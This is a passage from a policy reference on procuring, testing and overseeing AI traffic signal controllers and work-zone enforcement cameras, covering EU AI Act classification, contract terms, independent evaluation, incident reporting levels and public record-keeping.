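Under these examples, a learned controller that changes the lights would be high-risk. A tool that only suggests timings to an engineer is closer to the flow analysis example, so it might not be. Under the American memorandum, by contrast, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

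The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Controlling a traffic signal would be hard to describe as a narrow procedural task.

It is less certain whether the Act covers conventional systems. A recital in the Act says that its definition of AI should not cover systems based only on rules that people wrote to carry out operations automatically. Ordinary actuated control should therefore be outside the Act, but an adaptive system that predicts traffic might or might not be covered.

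The guidelines may also change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What high-risk status requires

A system labeled high-risk is still allowed, but its provider (usually the vendor) and deployer (here, the agency) take on legal duties. Under the Act's 2024 text, the provider must test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The system must record events automatically, and the agency must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

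None of this guarantees an outside test, because the 2024 text lets providers of road traffic systems assess conformity themselves. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned for and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A vendor could therefore avoid new assessments by including regular retraining in that plan, which gives an agency good reason to write its own retesting requirement into the contract.

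These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems, including those for road traffic, now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. An agency that buys a signal controller before December 2027 can ask for the same testing, logs and override functions in its contract.

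### Enforcement cameras under the AI Act

The European Commission lists smartphone use while driving among the offences that AI can check for without falling under the law enforcement or biometric categories. If the final guidelines keep this reading, software that flags a driver for holding a phone would generally be exempt from the Act's high-risk testing requirements, even though a wrong flag can lead to a fine. Data protection law and the rules of evidence would still apply.

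The classification depends on what the system does, so an added function could change it. Software that recognised the driver's face could count as biometrics. The Commission also warns that the way an agency stores and uses plate data can create surveillance risks, for example by letting someone's journeys be reconstructed. A contract can address this by prohibiting new functions, or new uses of the images, without the agency's written approval.

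### Work zone camera laws in 2026

In the United States, states set the main legal checks on cameras, and these checks vary a lot. The table compares three programmes, based on Land Line's *States turn to speed cameras in work zones* (2026) for Virginia and Alabama and AASHTO Journal's *CTDOT Stages Speed Cameras in Highway Work Zones* for Connecticut.

| State | Speeding and penalty | Checks |
|---|---|---|
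| Virginia | More than 10 mph over the limit; up to $100 | Enforcement only while workers are present; two warning signs; 30 days of warnings for new cameras installed after July 1; fines must pay for traffic safety |
| Alabama | More than 10 mph over the limit in interstate work zones; $250 | A driver awareness phase from October, before full enforcement |
| Connecticut | 10 mph or more over the limit; a warning, then $75 for a second offence within a year; $75 at once for 85 mph or more | State Police review of every case; masking of faces in images; warning signs |

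Virginia limits work zone camera enforcement to times when workers are present. This makes fines easier to justify, but cameras can't deter speeding when workers are absent. Narrow lanes and barriers may still be there at night, and most people who die in work zones are drivers and passengers.

Agencies could also use warning periods to test camera accuracy, but only if they measure errors. Connecticut tested its cameras for about eight months before they went live in June 2026. From March to May, they detected 8.4 million vehicles, 1.36 million of them (16%) above the limit. These figures describe drivers' speeds, and AASHTO Journal gives no figure for how often the cameras got a speed or a plate wrong.

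Neither article mentions calibration, an independent accuracy review or how the states pay their vendors. Other provisions show that legislatures can set such requirements. Section 1180-e of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law requires a yearly calibration check by an independent laboratory, and the state also requires the public crash comparison discussed earlier. Section 46.2-882.1 of the Virginia Code, which predates the 2026 changes, bases vendors' pay on the value of their goods and services instead of the number of violations.

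Paying a vendor per ticket makes careful checking expensive for the vendor. Suppose a vendor earns $25 for each paid ticket, and a stricter check would throw out 2,000 doubtful records a month. If drivers would have paid 1,500 of those tickets, the check costs the vendor $37,500 a month. A flat fee removes the vendor's incentive to avoid stricter checks, though an agency that keeps the fines may still have a similar incentive. Virginia's police forces and sheriffs collected $54 million from speed cameras in 2025, up from $33 million the year before, Land Line reports. The state's new law takes the money from local governments that don't spend it on traffic safety.

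Michigan still has time to settle these terms before it starts using work zone cameras, which it hopes to have running by the 2027 construction season (Hoxie, 2026, *Michigan work zone speed cameras could be active by 2027 construction season*).

### What makes an evaluation independent

A vendor that hires a university to evaluate its product can still control what the public learns. An agency can judge whether an evaluation is independent by asking who pays for it, who chooses the sites and the outcomes to measure, who holds the raw data, and who may publish the results.

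Payment is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence, because whoever pays nearly always has an interest in the result. An agency that has just announced a new system may want a favorable evaluation as much as the vendor does. It helps to set a fixed fee that is due when the evaluator delivers the report, whatever the findings. Money from a state research fund is better still, because then neither the agency nor the vendor pays the evaluator.

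The choice of sites can make a controller look effective when it isn't. Suppose a vendor installs controllers at 12 intersections and they have no effect, but random variation makes delay at each intersection rise or fall by about 10%. If the vendor reports only the four best results, they will show an average improvement of about 10%.

Choosing the outcomes after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely. If someone tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 40%. An evaluator should therefore fix the sites and the main outcomes in writing before the system starts.

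No one can check a vendor's work without access to the raw data. San Anselmo, for example, is redoing its traffic study after the vendor's own analysis. An evaluator who receives only the vendor's monthly summary can't tell whether it leaves out hours when the detectors failed.

The right to publish matters most when the results are bad, because if the vendor can veto a report, other agencies will see only the successful trials. The vendor still has a fair claim to protect its source code and correct factual errors, but thirty days to comment is enough for that.

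### Vendor tests and outside tests

Vendors have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They have the code and the training data, and they know what failures they have seen elsewhere. A vendor can run thousands of simulated hours overnight and find a fault before the agency could finish setting up the simulation. If every small correction had to wait for an outside laboratory, known faults would remain in deployed systems longer.

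The case for outside testing is that vendors have a conflict of interest and their results may not be comparable. A vendor decides when to stop looking for faults, and it loses money if it finds a serious one just before delivery. Vendors also measure performance differently. One may report peak-hour delay compared with an old fixed-time plan, while another reports all-day delay compared with well-tuned actuated control. An agency can't choose between them unless someone tests both products the same way.

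The vendor can run the full set of tests and hand over the results, while an outside evaluator repeats a random 5 or 10% of them and adds some that the vendor hasn't seen. If the evaluator's results differ from the vendor's on the repeated tests, the evaluator repeats more of the tests.

Cost is the strongest objection to outside evaluation, especially for small agencies. A hypothetical $60,000 evaluation would take 4% of the $1.4 million Las Vegas grant but 24% of San Anselmo's $250,000. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that federal agencies with fewer resources may struggle to build the same safeguards as richer ones.

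Small agencies can share the cost of an evaluation. The national manual allows several authorities to apply for one experiment with a common evaluation plan and team, and towns could evaluate a signal controller the same way. Ten towns that split a $100,000 evaluation would pay $10,000 each. They could share the simulator and bench tests, but each would still have to check its own detectors and crossings. An agency that can't afford its share should probably wait for another agency's published results.

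### Terms to put in the contract

The table summarizes six terms. The numbers are illustrative, and the agency's lawyers would have to adapt the wording to state law.

| Term | Substance |
|---|---|
| Data access | The agency owns the raw logs, test recordings and results. The vendor supplies them in a documented format within five working days, to the agency and to any evaluator it names. The vendor may not train other products on the data without written permission. |
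| Notice of updates | The vendor gives 30 days' written notice of any change to software, trained models, thresholds or settings, including changes on its own servers. For an urgent security fix, it gives notice before installation and a full explanation within two days. |
| Retesting | No update goes live until it passes the tests the agency has chosen for that kind of change. The vendor keeps the previous version ready to restore. It pays for any retest after a failure. |
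| Pre-stated outcomes | The contract names the sites, the main outcomes, the comparison and the pass marks before installation. Later changes need a dated written reason, which the final report includes. |
| Publication | The evaluator may publish the full results, good or bad. The vendor has 30 days to point out errors and trade secrets, but can't block publication. |
| Right to stop | The agency may switch the system off at any time for safety, without a penalty. The vendor's fees stop until the system passes again. Signals and detectors must keep working without the vendor's software. |

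Parts of this follow the federal memorandum, which recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to their data and avoid depending on one vendor. It also calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A contract should let the agency decide which changes are significant, which it can do if the vendor has to give notice of every change.

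The agency should also have the right to order a retest when conditions around an intersection change. A new school next to it, for example, can make old test results misleading even if the software hasn't changed. The agency would pay for this retest because the vendor didn't cause the change.

Vendors will charge more for these terms, and some may refuse them. Buyers benefit from learning before a purchase that a vendor won't share logs or announce updates. They can more easily accept a refusal to hand over source code, because most of the tests described in this reference don't need it.

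### A signal purchase

Suppose a city wants to buy a $600,000 learned controller for 12 coordinated signals, partly with federal highway money. It completes the systems engineering analysis before asking for the funds. The signals will show ordinary displays, so the city doesn't apply for an experiment, but it writes to FHWA to confirm that it doesn't need to.

The city hires a university team for a fixed $45,000, or 7.5% of the price. The contract names three main outcomes: the longest wait after a call, conflicts involving each group of road users, and average delay compared with retuned actuated control. The 12 signals form two groups of six neighbours, and the evaluator draws lots to decide which group goes first. This stops the vendor from choosing the easier group, but with only two groups, other differences between them could still affect the results.

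The city pays 40% on installation and 40% when the controller has passed every stage of testing. It holds back the last 20%, or $120,000, for a year and pays it only if the vendor has met its duties on data and updates.

Seven months later, the vendor notifies the city of a retrained version. In simulation, it cuts delay from 27 seconds to 25, but conflicts involving pedestrians rise from 20 to 35 over the same number of hours. That difference is about twice what chance would normally produce. The contract allows no increase for any group of road users, so the city keeps the old version. Without the notice clause, a vendor that hosts the software could have installed the new version overnight, and the city might have learned of it only from complaints.

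Frequent updates could make this arrangement too expensive. If a full retest costs $8,000 and the vendor updates every month, testing would cost $96,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the original evaluation. The city can limit planned updates to two a year and use a shorter test for small corrections. If an urgent security fix arrives between planned updates, the signals can run on actuated control until the fix passes its test.

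### A camera purchase

Suppose a state leases four cameras that detect speeding and phone use in work zones. It pays $15,000 a month for each, regardless of the number of tickets. State law allows fines only when workers are present and requires 30 days of warnings first, as in Virginia.

The road works contractor, not the camera vendor, knows when the crew arrived and left, so the state also has to use the construction contract to require the contractor to keep a time-stamped log. Without this log, the state may have thousands of accurate photographs that it can't use.

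The warning period serves as the acceptance test. The contract requires at least 80% of phone flags to be correct, and an outside auditor labels 40 random flags a day, as described in the section on checking cameras. After ten days, the auditor finds that 65% are correct. The vendor raises the software's threshold, and in a second ten-day sample 95% are correct, so fines can begin on time. If the second sample had also failed, the contract would have limited the cameras to warnings until they passed.

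A later update, even one remote change to a threshold, could bring the wrong flags back without any visible change at the roadside. The contract's notice clause therefore has to cover changes to settings as well as new software.

The state pays an independent laboratory to calibrate the radar used for speed readings, and it repeats the test drives after each upgrade. It also defines each published count in the contract so that it doesn't end up with two totals for the same events, as Washington's two agencies did.

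The right to stop a camera needs an extra term for fines, because some may already be in the mail. When the state suspends a camera, it should also put on hold every unpaid notice that the fault could have affected. If 300 drivers have already paid $100 each, refunds will cost $30,000. The vendor should pay for the refunds if its equipment or software was at fault, and the state should pay if its own record of the speed limit was wrong.

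## Recording, reporting and learning from incidents

Even if a contract lets an agency switch off a faulty system, the agency can't use that right until someone notices the fault. Many faults go unnoticed because they don't cause a crash. A cyclist the detector misses may give up waiting and cross on red, and a driver police stop by mistake may just drive on afterward. The agency can learn from these events only if staff know what to report and the system records what it did.

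### Three levels of incident

The levels and deadlines in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Signals | Cameras | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm or danger | A death or injury to which the signal may have contributed; conflicting greens; a shortened clearance interval | An injury during a mistaken stop; a wrongful prosecution or loss of licence | Phone call within 24 hours, written report within 5 days |
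| 2. Single failure | A near miss; a missed pedestrian or cyclist; an unplanned fallback to a simpler mode | A wrongful stop, warning or fine | Log entry the same day, summary every month |
| 3. Pattern | Missed calls, long waits or fallbacks above their usual rate | Wrong flags or cancelled fines above their usual rate | Written report within 5 days of crossing a set threshold |

The duty to report should start with an allegation, because an agency or vendor that can wait for proof has a reason to investigate slowly. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which covers crashes of automated vehicles, the reporting period begins when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it.

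Level 3 needs a threshold that chance won't cross too often. Suppose reviewers check 400 of a camera's flags a week and normally reject 35% of them, or 140 on average, with a standard error of about 9.5. A threshold two standard errors above the average, at 159 rejections, would produce a false alarm about once a year. A threshold three standard errors above, at 169, would produce one about every 14 years. The agency can use the lower threshold to prompt a check and the higher one to require a report.

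### What a police crash report leaves out

Police usually arrive after a crash, when the signal may be running normally. An officer can check that the lamps work and take statements, but can't tell whether a detector registered someone four minutes earlier or which software version was running. If a detector misses a cyclist, who gives up waiting, crosses on red and is hit by a car, the officer will probably record that the cyclist ran a red light, but not why. Similarly, a rear-end crash after a badly timed yellow may appear in the report only as a driver following too closely.

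The signal's log can supply some of the missing information. The National Academies describe a report that shows detector activity alongside the vehicle and pedestrian phases. Agencies can check it after a crash to help determine whether a driver ran a red light or a turning driver failed to yield to someone with a walk signal. To find out whether software contributed to the crash, investigators also need to know what the software requested and what inputs it received.

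### Records to keep

The table lists matching records for a signal event and a camera error. The agency needs access to all of them, including those on the vendor's servers, and the contract should provide for this.

| Record | Signal event | Camera error |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Versions and settings of the timing and detection software | Version of the image software and its threshold for a flag |
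| Sensor data | Raw detections, and the calls that reached the controller | Original image and the frames around it; radar reading and last calibration |
| Decision | Every phase the software requested, including refused requests | The flag, its confidence score, the plate and the speed limit applied |
| Result | Phases displayed, from the controller and the conflict monitor | What the officer found, or the notice, payment and any appeal |
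| Human actions | Overrides, with the operator's name and the time | The reviewer, the decision and how long the image was open |
| Clocks | Last synchronisation and the size of any correction | The same for the camera, the speed limit sign and the crew's log |
| Independent evidence | Video, where the law allows it | Photograph or log of the sign; proof that workers were present |

Some controllers already log events to the nearest tenth of a second. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues, 2012) defines shared codes for these events, so that engineers can read logs from different manufacturers. The codes cover the start of each green, yellow and walk signal, as well as calls, manual control, flashing operation, power failures and clock changes. An update under the same title (Li, Hainen and colleagues, 2019) included minor changes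 to three codes in 2020.

The 2012 list leaves gaps for an investigator. It has no code for the software version or for a request that the controller refused, and its code for manual control doesn't identify who used it. The controller logs detector events only after applying any programmed delay or extension, so if a camera never registers a cyclist, the log has no entry. A missing pedestrian call doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because the controller doesn't record these calls where the walk signal comes up automatically. For some movements, the logged colour comes from the controller's programming and may differ from the lamp on the street, which makes the conflict monitor's record important.

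Clock errors can reverse the apparent cause of a crash. Suppose the signal log shows that a green light ended at 5:00:20 p.m., followed by a 3.5-second yellow, and the video shows a driver entering the intersection at 5:00:18. The driver seems to have had a green light. But if the video clock was six seconds slow, the driver entered at 5:00:24, on red.

### A cyclist missed after an update

In this invented case, a vendor updates the detection cameras at 24 intersections on a Monday night. At 6:10 p.m. on Thursday, a cyclist phones the traffic centre to report that, for three evenings in a row, she has not got a green light on her side street unless a car pulled up behind her.

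The operator logs the complaint and switches the signal to its stored plan, the step on the fallback ladder that gives every phase a green without relying on a detector. The next cyclist will get a green within a couple of minutes, with no change to the camera software. The other 23 intersections received the same update, so the operator switches them too, before anyone knows the cause.

An engineer then saves the evidence. The system overwrites video after two weeks, so she copies the video and logs from the ten days before the update and the three days after it. She also saves both software versions with their settings. The vendor restores the old version only after she has finished, because restoring it earlier might have erased the setting at fault.

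Staff go through the video from the first intersection and label every cyclist who reached the stop line with no car nearby. The old software version missed 1 of the 60 recorded before the update, and the new version missed 7 of the 18 recorded after it. Darker or wetter evenings might explain part of the increase, so the engineer runs both versions on all 78 recordings. The old version misses 2 and the new one misses 29, so the software is the main cause. The vendor finds that the update raised the confidence threshold to reduce false calls from headlights.

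If the other sites also had about six cyclists a day each, the update caused roughly 160 missed calls in three days. The agency checks recent crashes at all 24 intersections and finds that a car hit a cyclist at one of them on Wednesday. According to the police report, the cyclist entered on red. The video shows that he waited four minutes before entering, and the controller log has no call from his street. The agency reclassifies the incident from level 2 to level 1.

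The agency sends these records to the police and tells the injured cyclist about them, since the cyclist may need them for an insurance claim. It also contacts the woman who complained, posts notices at the intersections and informs the state transportation department. The vendor warns its other customers.

Before the vendor's corrected version goes live, it must detect every cyclist the old version detected in the saved recordings, then pass tests with staged crossings at dusk. The side streets had no limit on the time between greens, so the agency also adds a 120-second limit at all 24 sites as a backup. Within 30 days, the agency publishes a short account of the fault, the crash and the changes, and explains that the figure of 160 is an estimate based on one intersection.

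### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

In the European Union, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the vendor, to report serious incidents to a national authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that harms people's collective interests across several countries;
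- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as an injury that puts someone in hospital.

The provider can send an incomplete report first. An agency that identifies a serious incident would have to tell the provider within 24 hours, and would take over the provider's duties if it got no answer within another 24 hours. Indirect harm also counts, which in principle could include the injury to the cyclist who crossed on red after a missed call.

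For road traffic systems, however, the draft limits this duty to reporting violations of fundamental rights, because two other EU laws already require incident reports in the sector. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires notice within 24 hours when an incident significantly disrupts an essential service. NIS2, a cybersecurity law, requires a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice.

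One injured cyclist doesn't significantly disrupt a city's traffic, so nobody may have to report the injury under any of the three laws. That would be hard to defend, since the AI Act narrows its own reporting duty only where other EU law has equivalent rules. The duty to report violations of fundamental rights is also narrow, because the Commission wants reports only of significant, large-scale violations. A detector that misses wheelchair users across a city might qualify, but a single faulty camera probably wouldn't.

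The draft also affects how quickly a vendor can restore an old version. A provider has to inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later investigation, and the draft lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. The order of steps in the invented case would still work, because the stored plan protects people at once without changing the detection software, which gives the vendor time to save a copy and send the notice.

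Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from the same day. The high-risk rules for road traffic systems now start in December 2027, so Article 73 probably has no practical effect on signals before then. A vendor should still get legal advice on whether the start date of the reporting duty has moved.

### The American order for automated vehicles

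The United States has a well-developed reporting scheme for automated vehicles. NHTSA's order applies to named companies and covers crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deploys. For vehicles that can do all the driving themselves, companies must also report tow-away crashes within five days and include many crashes with only property damage in monthly reports. The penalty for not complying is up to $27,874 per violation per day.

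NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not cover signals or roadside cameras. It covers equipment that is on a vehicle or controls one, and it does not apply to government entities. If a driverless car hit a cyclist whom a signal had failed to detect, the order would require the car's operator to report the crash, but it would require nothing from the agency that runs the signal or from the signal's vendor.

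There appears to be no equivalent federal reporting duty for road signals or work zone cameras, though state laws and grant conditions may require some reports. New York's comparison of crashes in work zones with and without cameras is one example, but it doesn't cover camera errors.

NHTSA's experience is still useful to anyone designing such a duty. Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days and dropped duplicate reports. With these and other changes, it now estimates the yearly work at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA directly about the most noteworthy crashes. A city can't count on that,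 so a quick phone call with a written report later seems a better rule for level 1.

### Reporting failures at rail crossings

A closer American model covers the warning lights and gates where a road crosses a railway. Railroads must report every activation failure within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. An activation failure means the warning didn't start at least 20 seconds before a train arrived, or didn't show that a train was on the crossing. If a train hits a road user during such a failure, the railroad must also phone a national centre within 24 hours.

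The Federal Railroad Administration's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2026) estimates that 784 railroads will together send about 250 failure reports a year but make only two phone calls to report collisions. A regulator that heard only about collisions would have two cases a year to learn from instead of 250. Each failure report takes about ten minutes, for a total of 42 hours a year across the industry. Railroads state the cause on the form, such as an equipment fault or a human error, which helps the regulator check whether its maintenance and testing standards work.

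Railroads must respond to failures as well as report them. The Federal Railroad Administration's *49 CFR 234.105* (2016) requires them to start warning road users promptly after a credible report of an activation failure. When an essential component fails, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires them to find the cause and repair the fault without undue delay.

A similar rule for signals could define a failure as a wait beyond the agency's limit, or a walk signal that never comes. But there are far more road signals than failed rail crossings, and many belong to small towns. If agencies sent a regulator every missed call, the serious cases would be hard to find, so a national rule should probably start with levels 1 and 3.

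### Public reports or confidential ones

In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly, but not for accidents or crimes.

A traffic operator who took 12 minutes to recognise that a camera picture had frozen might describe the mistake in a confidential report but not in a public one with the city's name on it. The operator's account could explain why the picture looked believable, which equipment logs do not record. Public reports also create legal risk because an injured person's lawyer can use them, and staff who expect that may write as little as possible.

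Voluntary reports can't show how common a failure is. A city that sends 20 reports may just have more candid staff than a city that sends two. Keeping reports confidential can also protect a vendor that has known about a defect for months. Removing names does little to hide the source of a report when only one city in a state uses a learned controller. An agency may not be able to promise confidentiality if the state's public records law covers the reports.

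Public and confidential reporting suit different events. When equipment automatically logs an event, such as a signal switching to flashing, the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's candour, and the agency can publish it. Injuries and known defects in vendors' products should also be public, because other road users may face the same danger. Confidential reports are more useful for human mistakes and near misses that only one person saw. If state law protects these reports, a university could collect them for several states, which would make individual cities harder to identify.

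Public reports also need some privacy protection. NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day, and removes the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. It also lets companies ask to keep parts of the written account confidential. For signals, that exception should be narrow, because other agencies would learn more from the written account than from any other part of the report.

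### A proposed minimum public record

The table is a proposal, not an existing standard. An agency could publish these figures every quarter. One system-hour means one signal or camera operating for one hour.

| Subject | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Signal faults | Unplanned fallbacks; conflicting signals | System-hours |
| Missed people | Missed pedestrians and cyclists, by group | Crossings checked on video |
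| Wrong flags | Flags that a reviewer or auditor rejected | Images reviewed, and drivers who passed |
| Wrongful enforcement | Mistaken stops; fines cancelled because of an error | Stops made, and notices mailed |
| Serious incidents | Every level 1 incident, with the month, the place and a short account | System-hours |
| Software changes | Date, version and sites of each update or withdrawal | None |

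NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the public can't calculate crash rates from the data. Counts of signal incidents also need a denominator, such as hours of operation. Suppose a city with 500 signals has 12 unplanned fallbacks in a 30-day month and a town with 40 signals has four. The town's rate is 13.9 per 100,000 system-hours, about four times the city's rate of 3.3.

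Agencies need to report wrong flags both as a share of all flags and per 10,000 passing drivers. In the earlier example, the share nearly doubled when fewer drivers used their phones, but the number per 10,000 drivers barely changed, from 98 to 100. If only the share rises, drivers' behaviour has probably changed, but if both figures rise, the software or camera may have a fault. Arkansas, which reportedly doesn't track false positives, could publish both figures without keeping any images.

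Agencies need to check video to count missed pedestrians, because few people complain. If a city receives five complaints in a quarter with 60,000 crossings, the complaints suggest a miss rate below 0.01%. If staff check 600 randomly chosen crossings and find six misses, the estimated rate is about 1%, or about 600 misses that quarter. NHTSA warns that manufacturers with better data recording may report more crashes simply because they learn of more. An agency that checks more video will also find more misses, so it should publish the number of crossings it checked, even when it found no misses.
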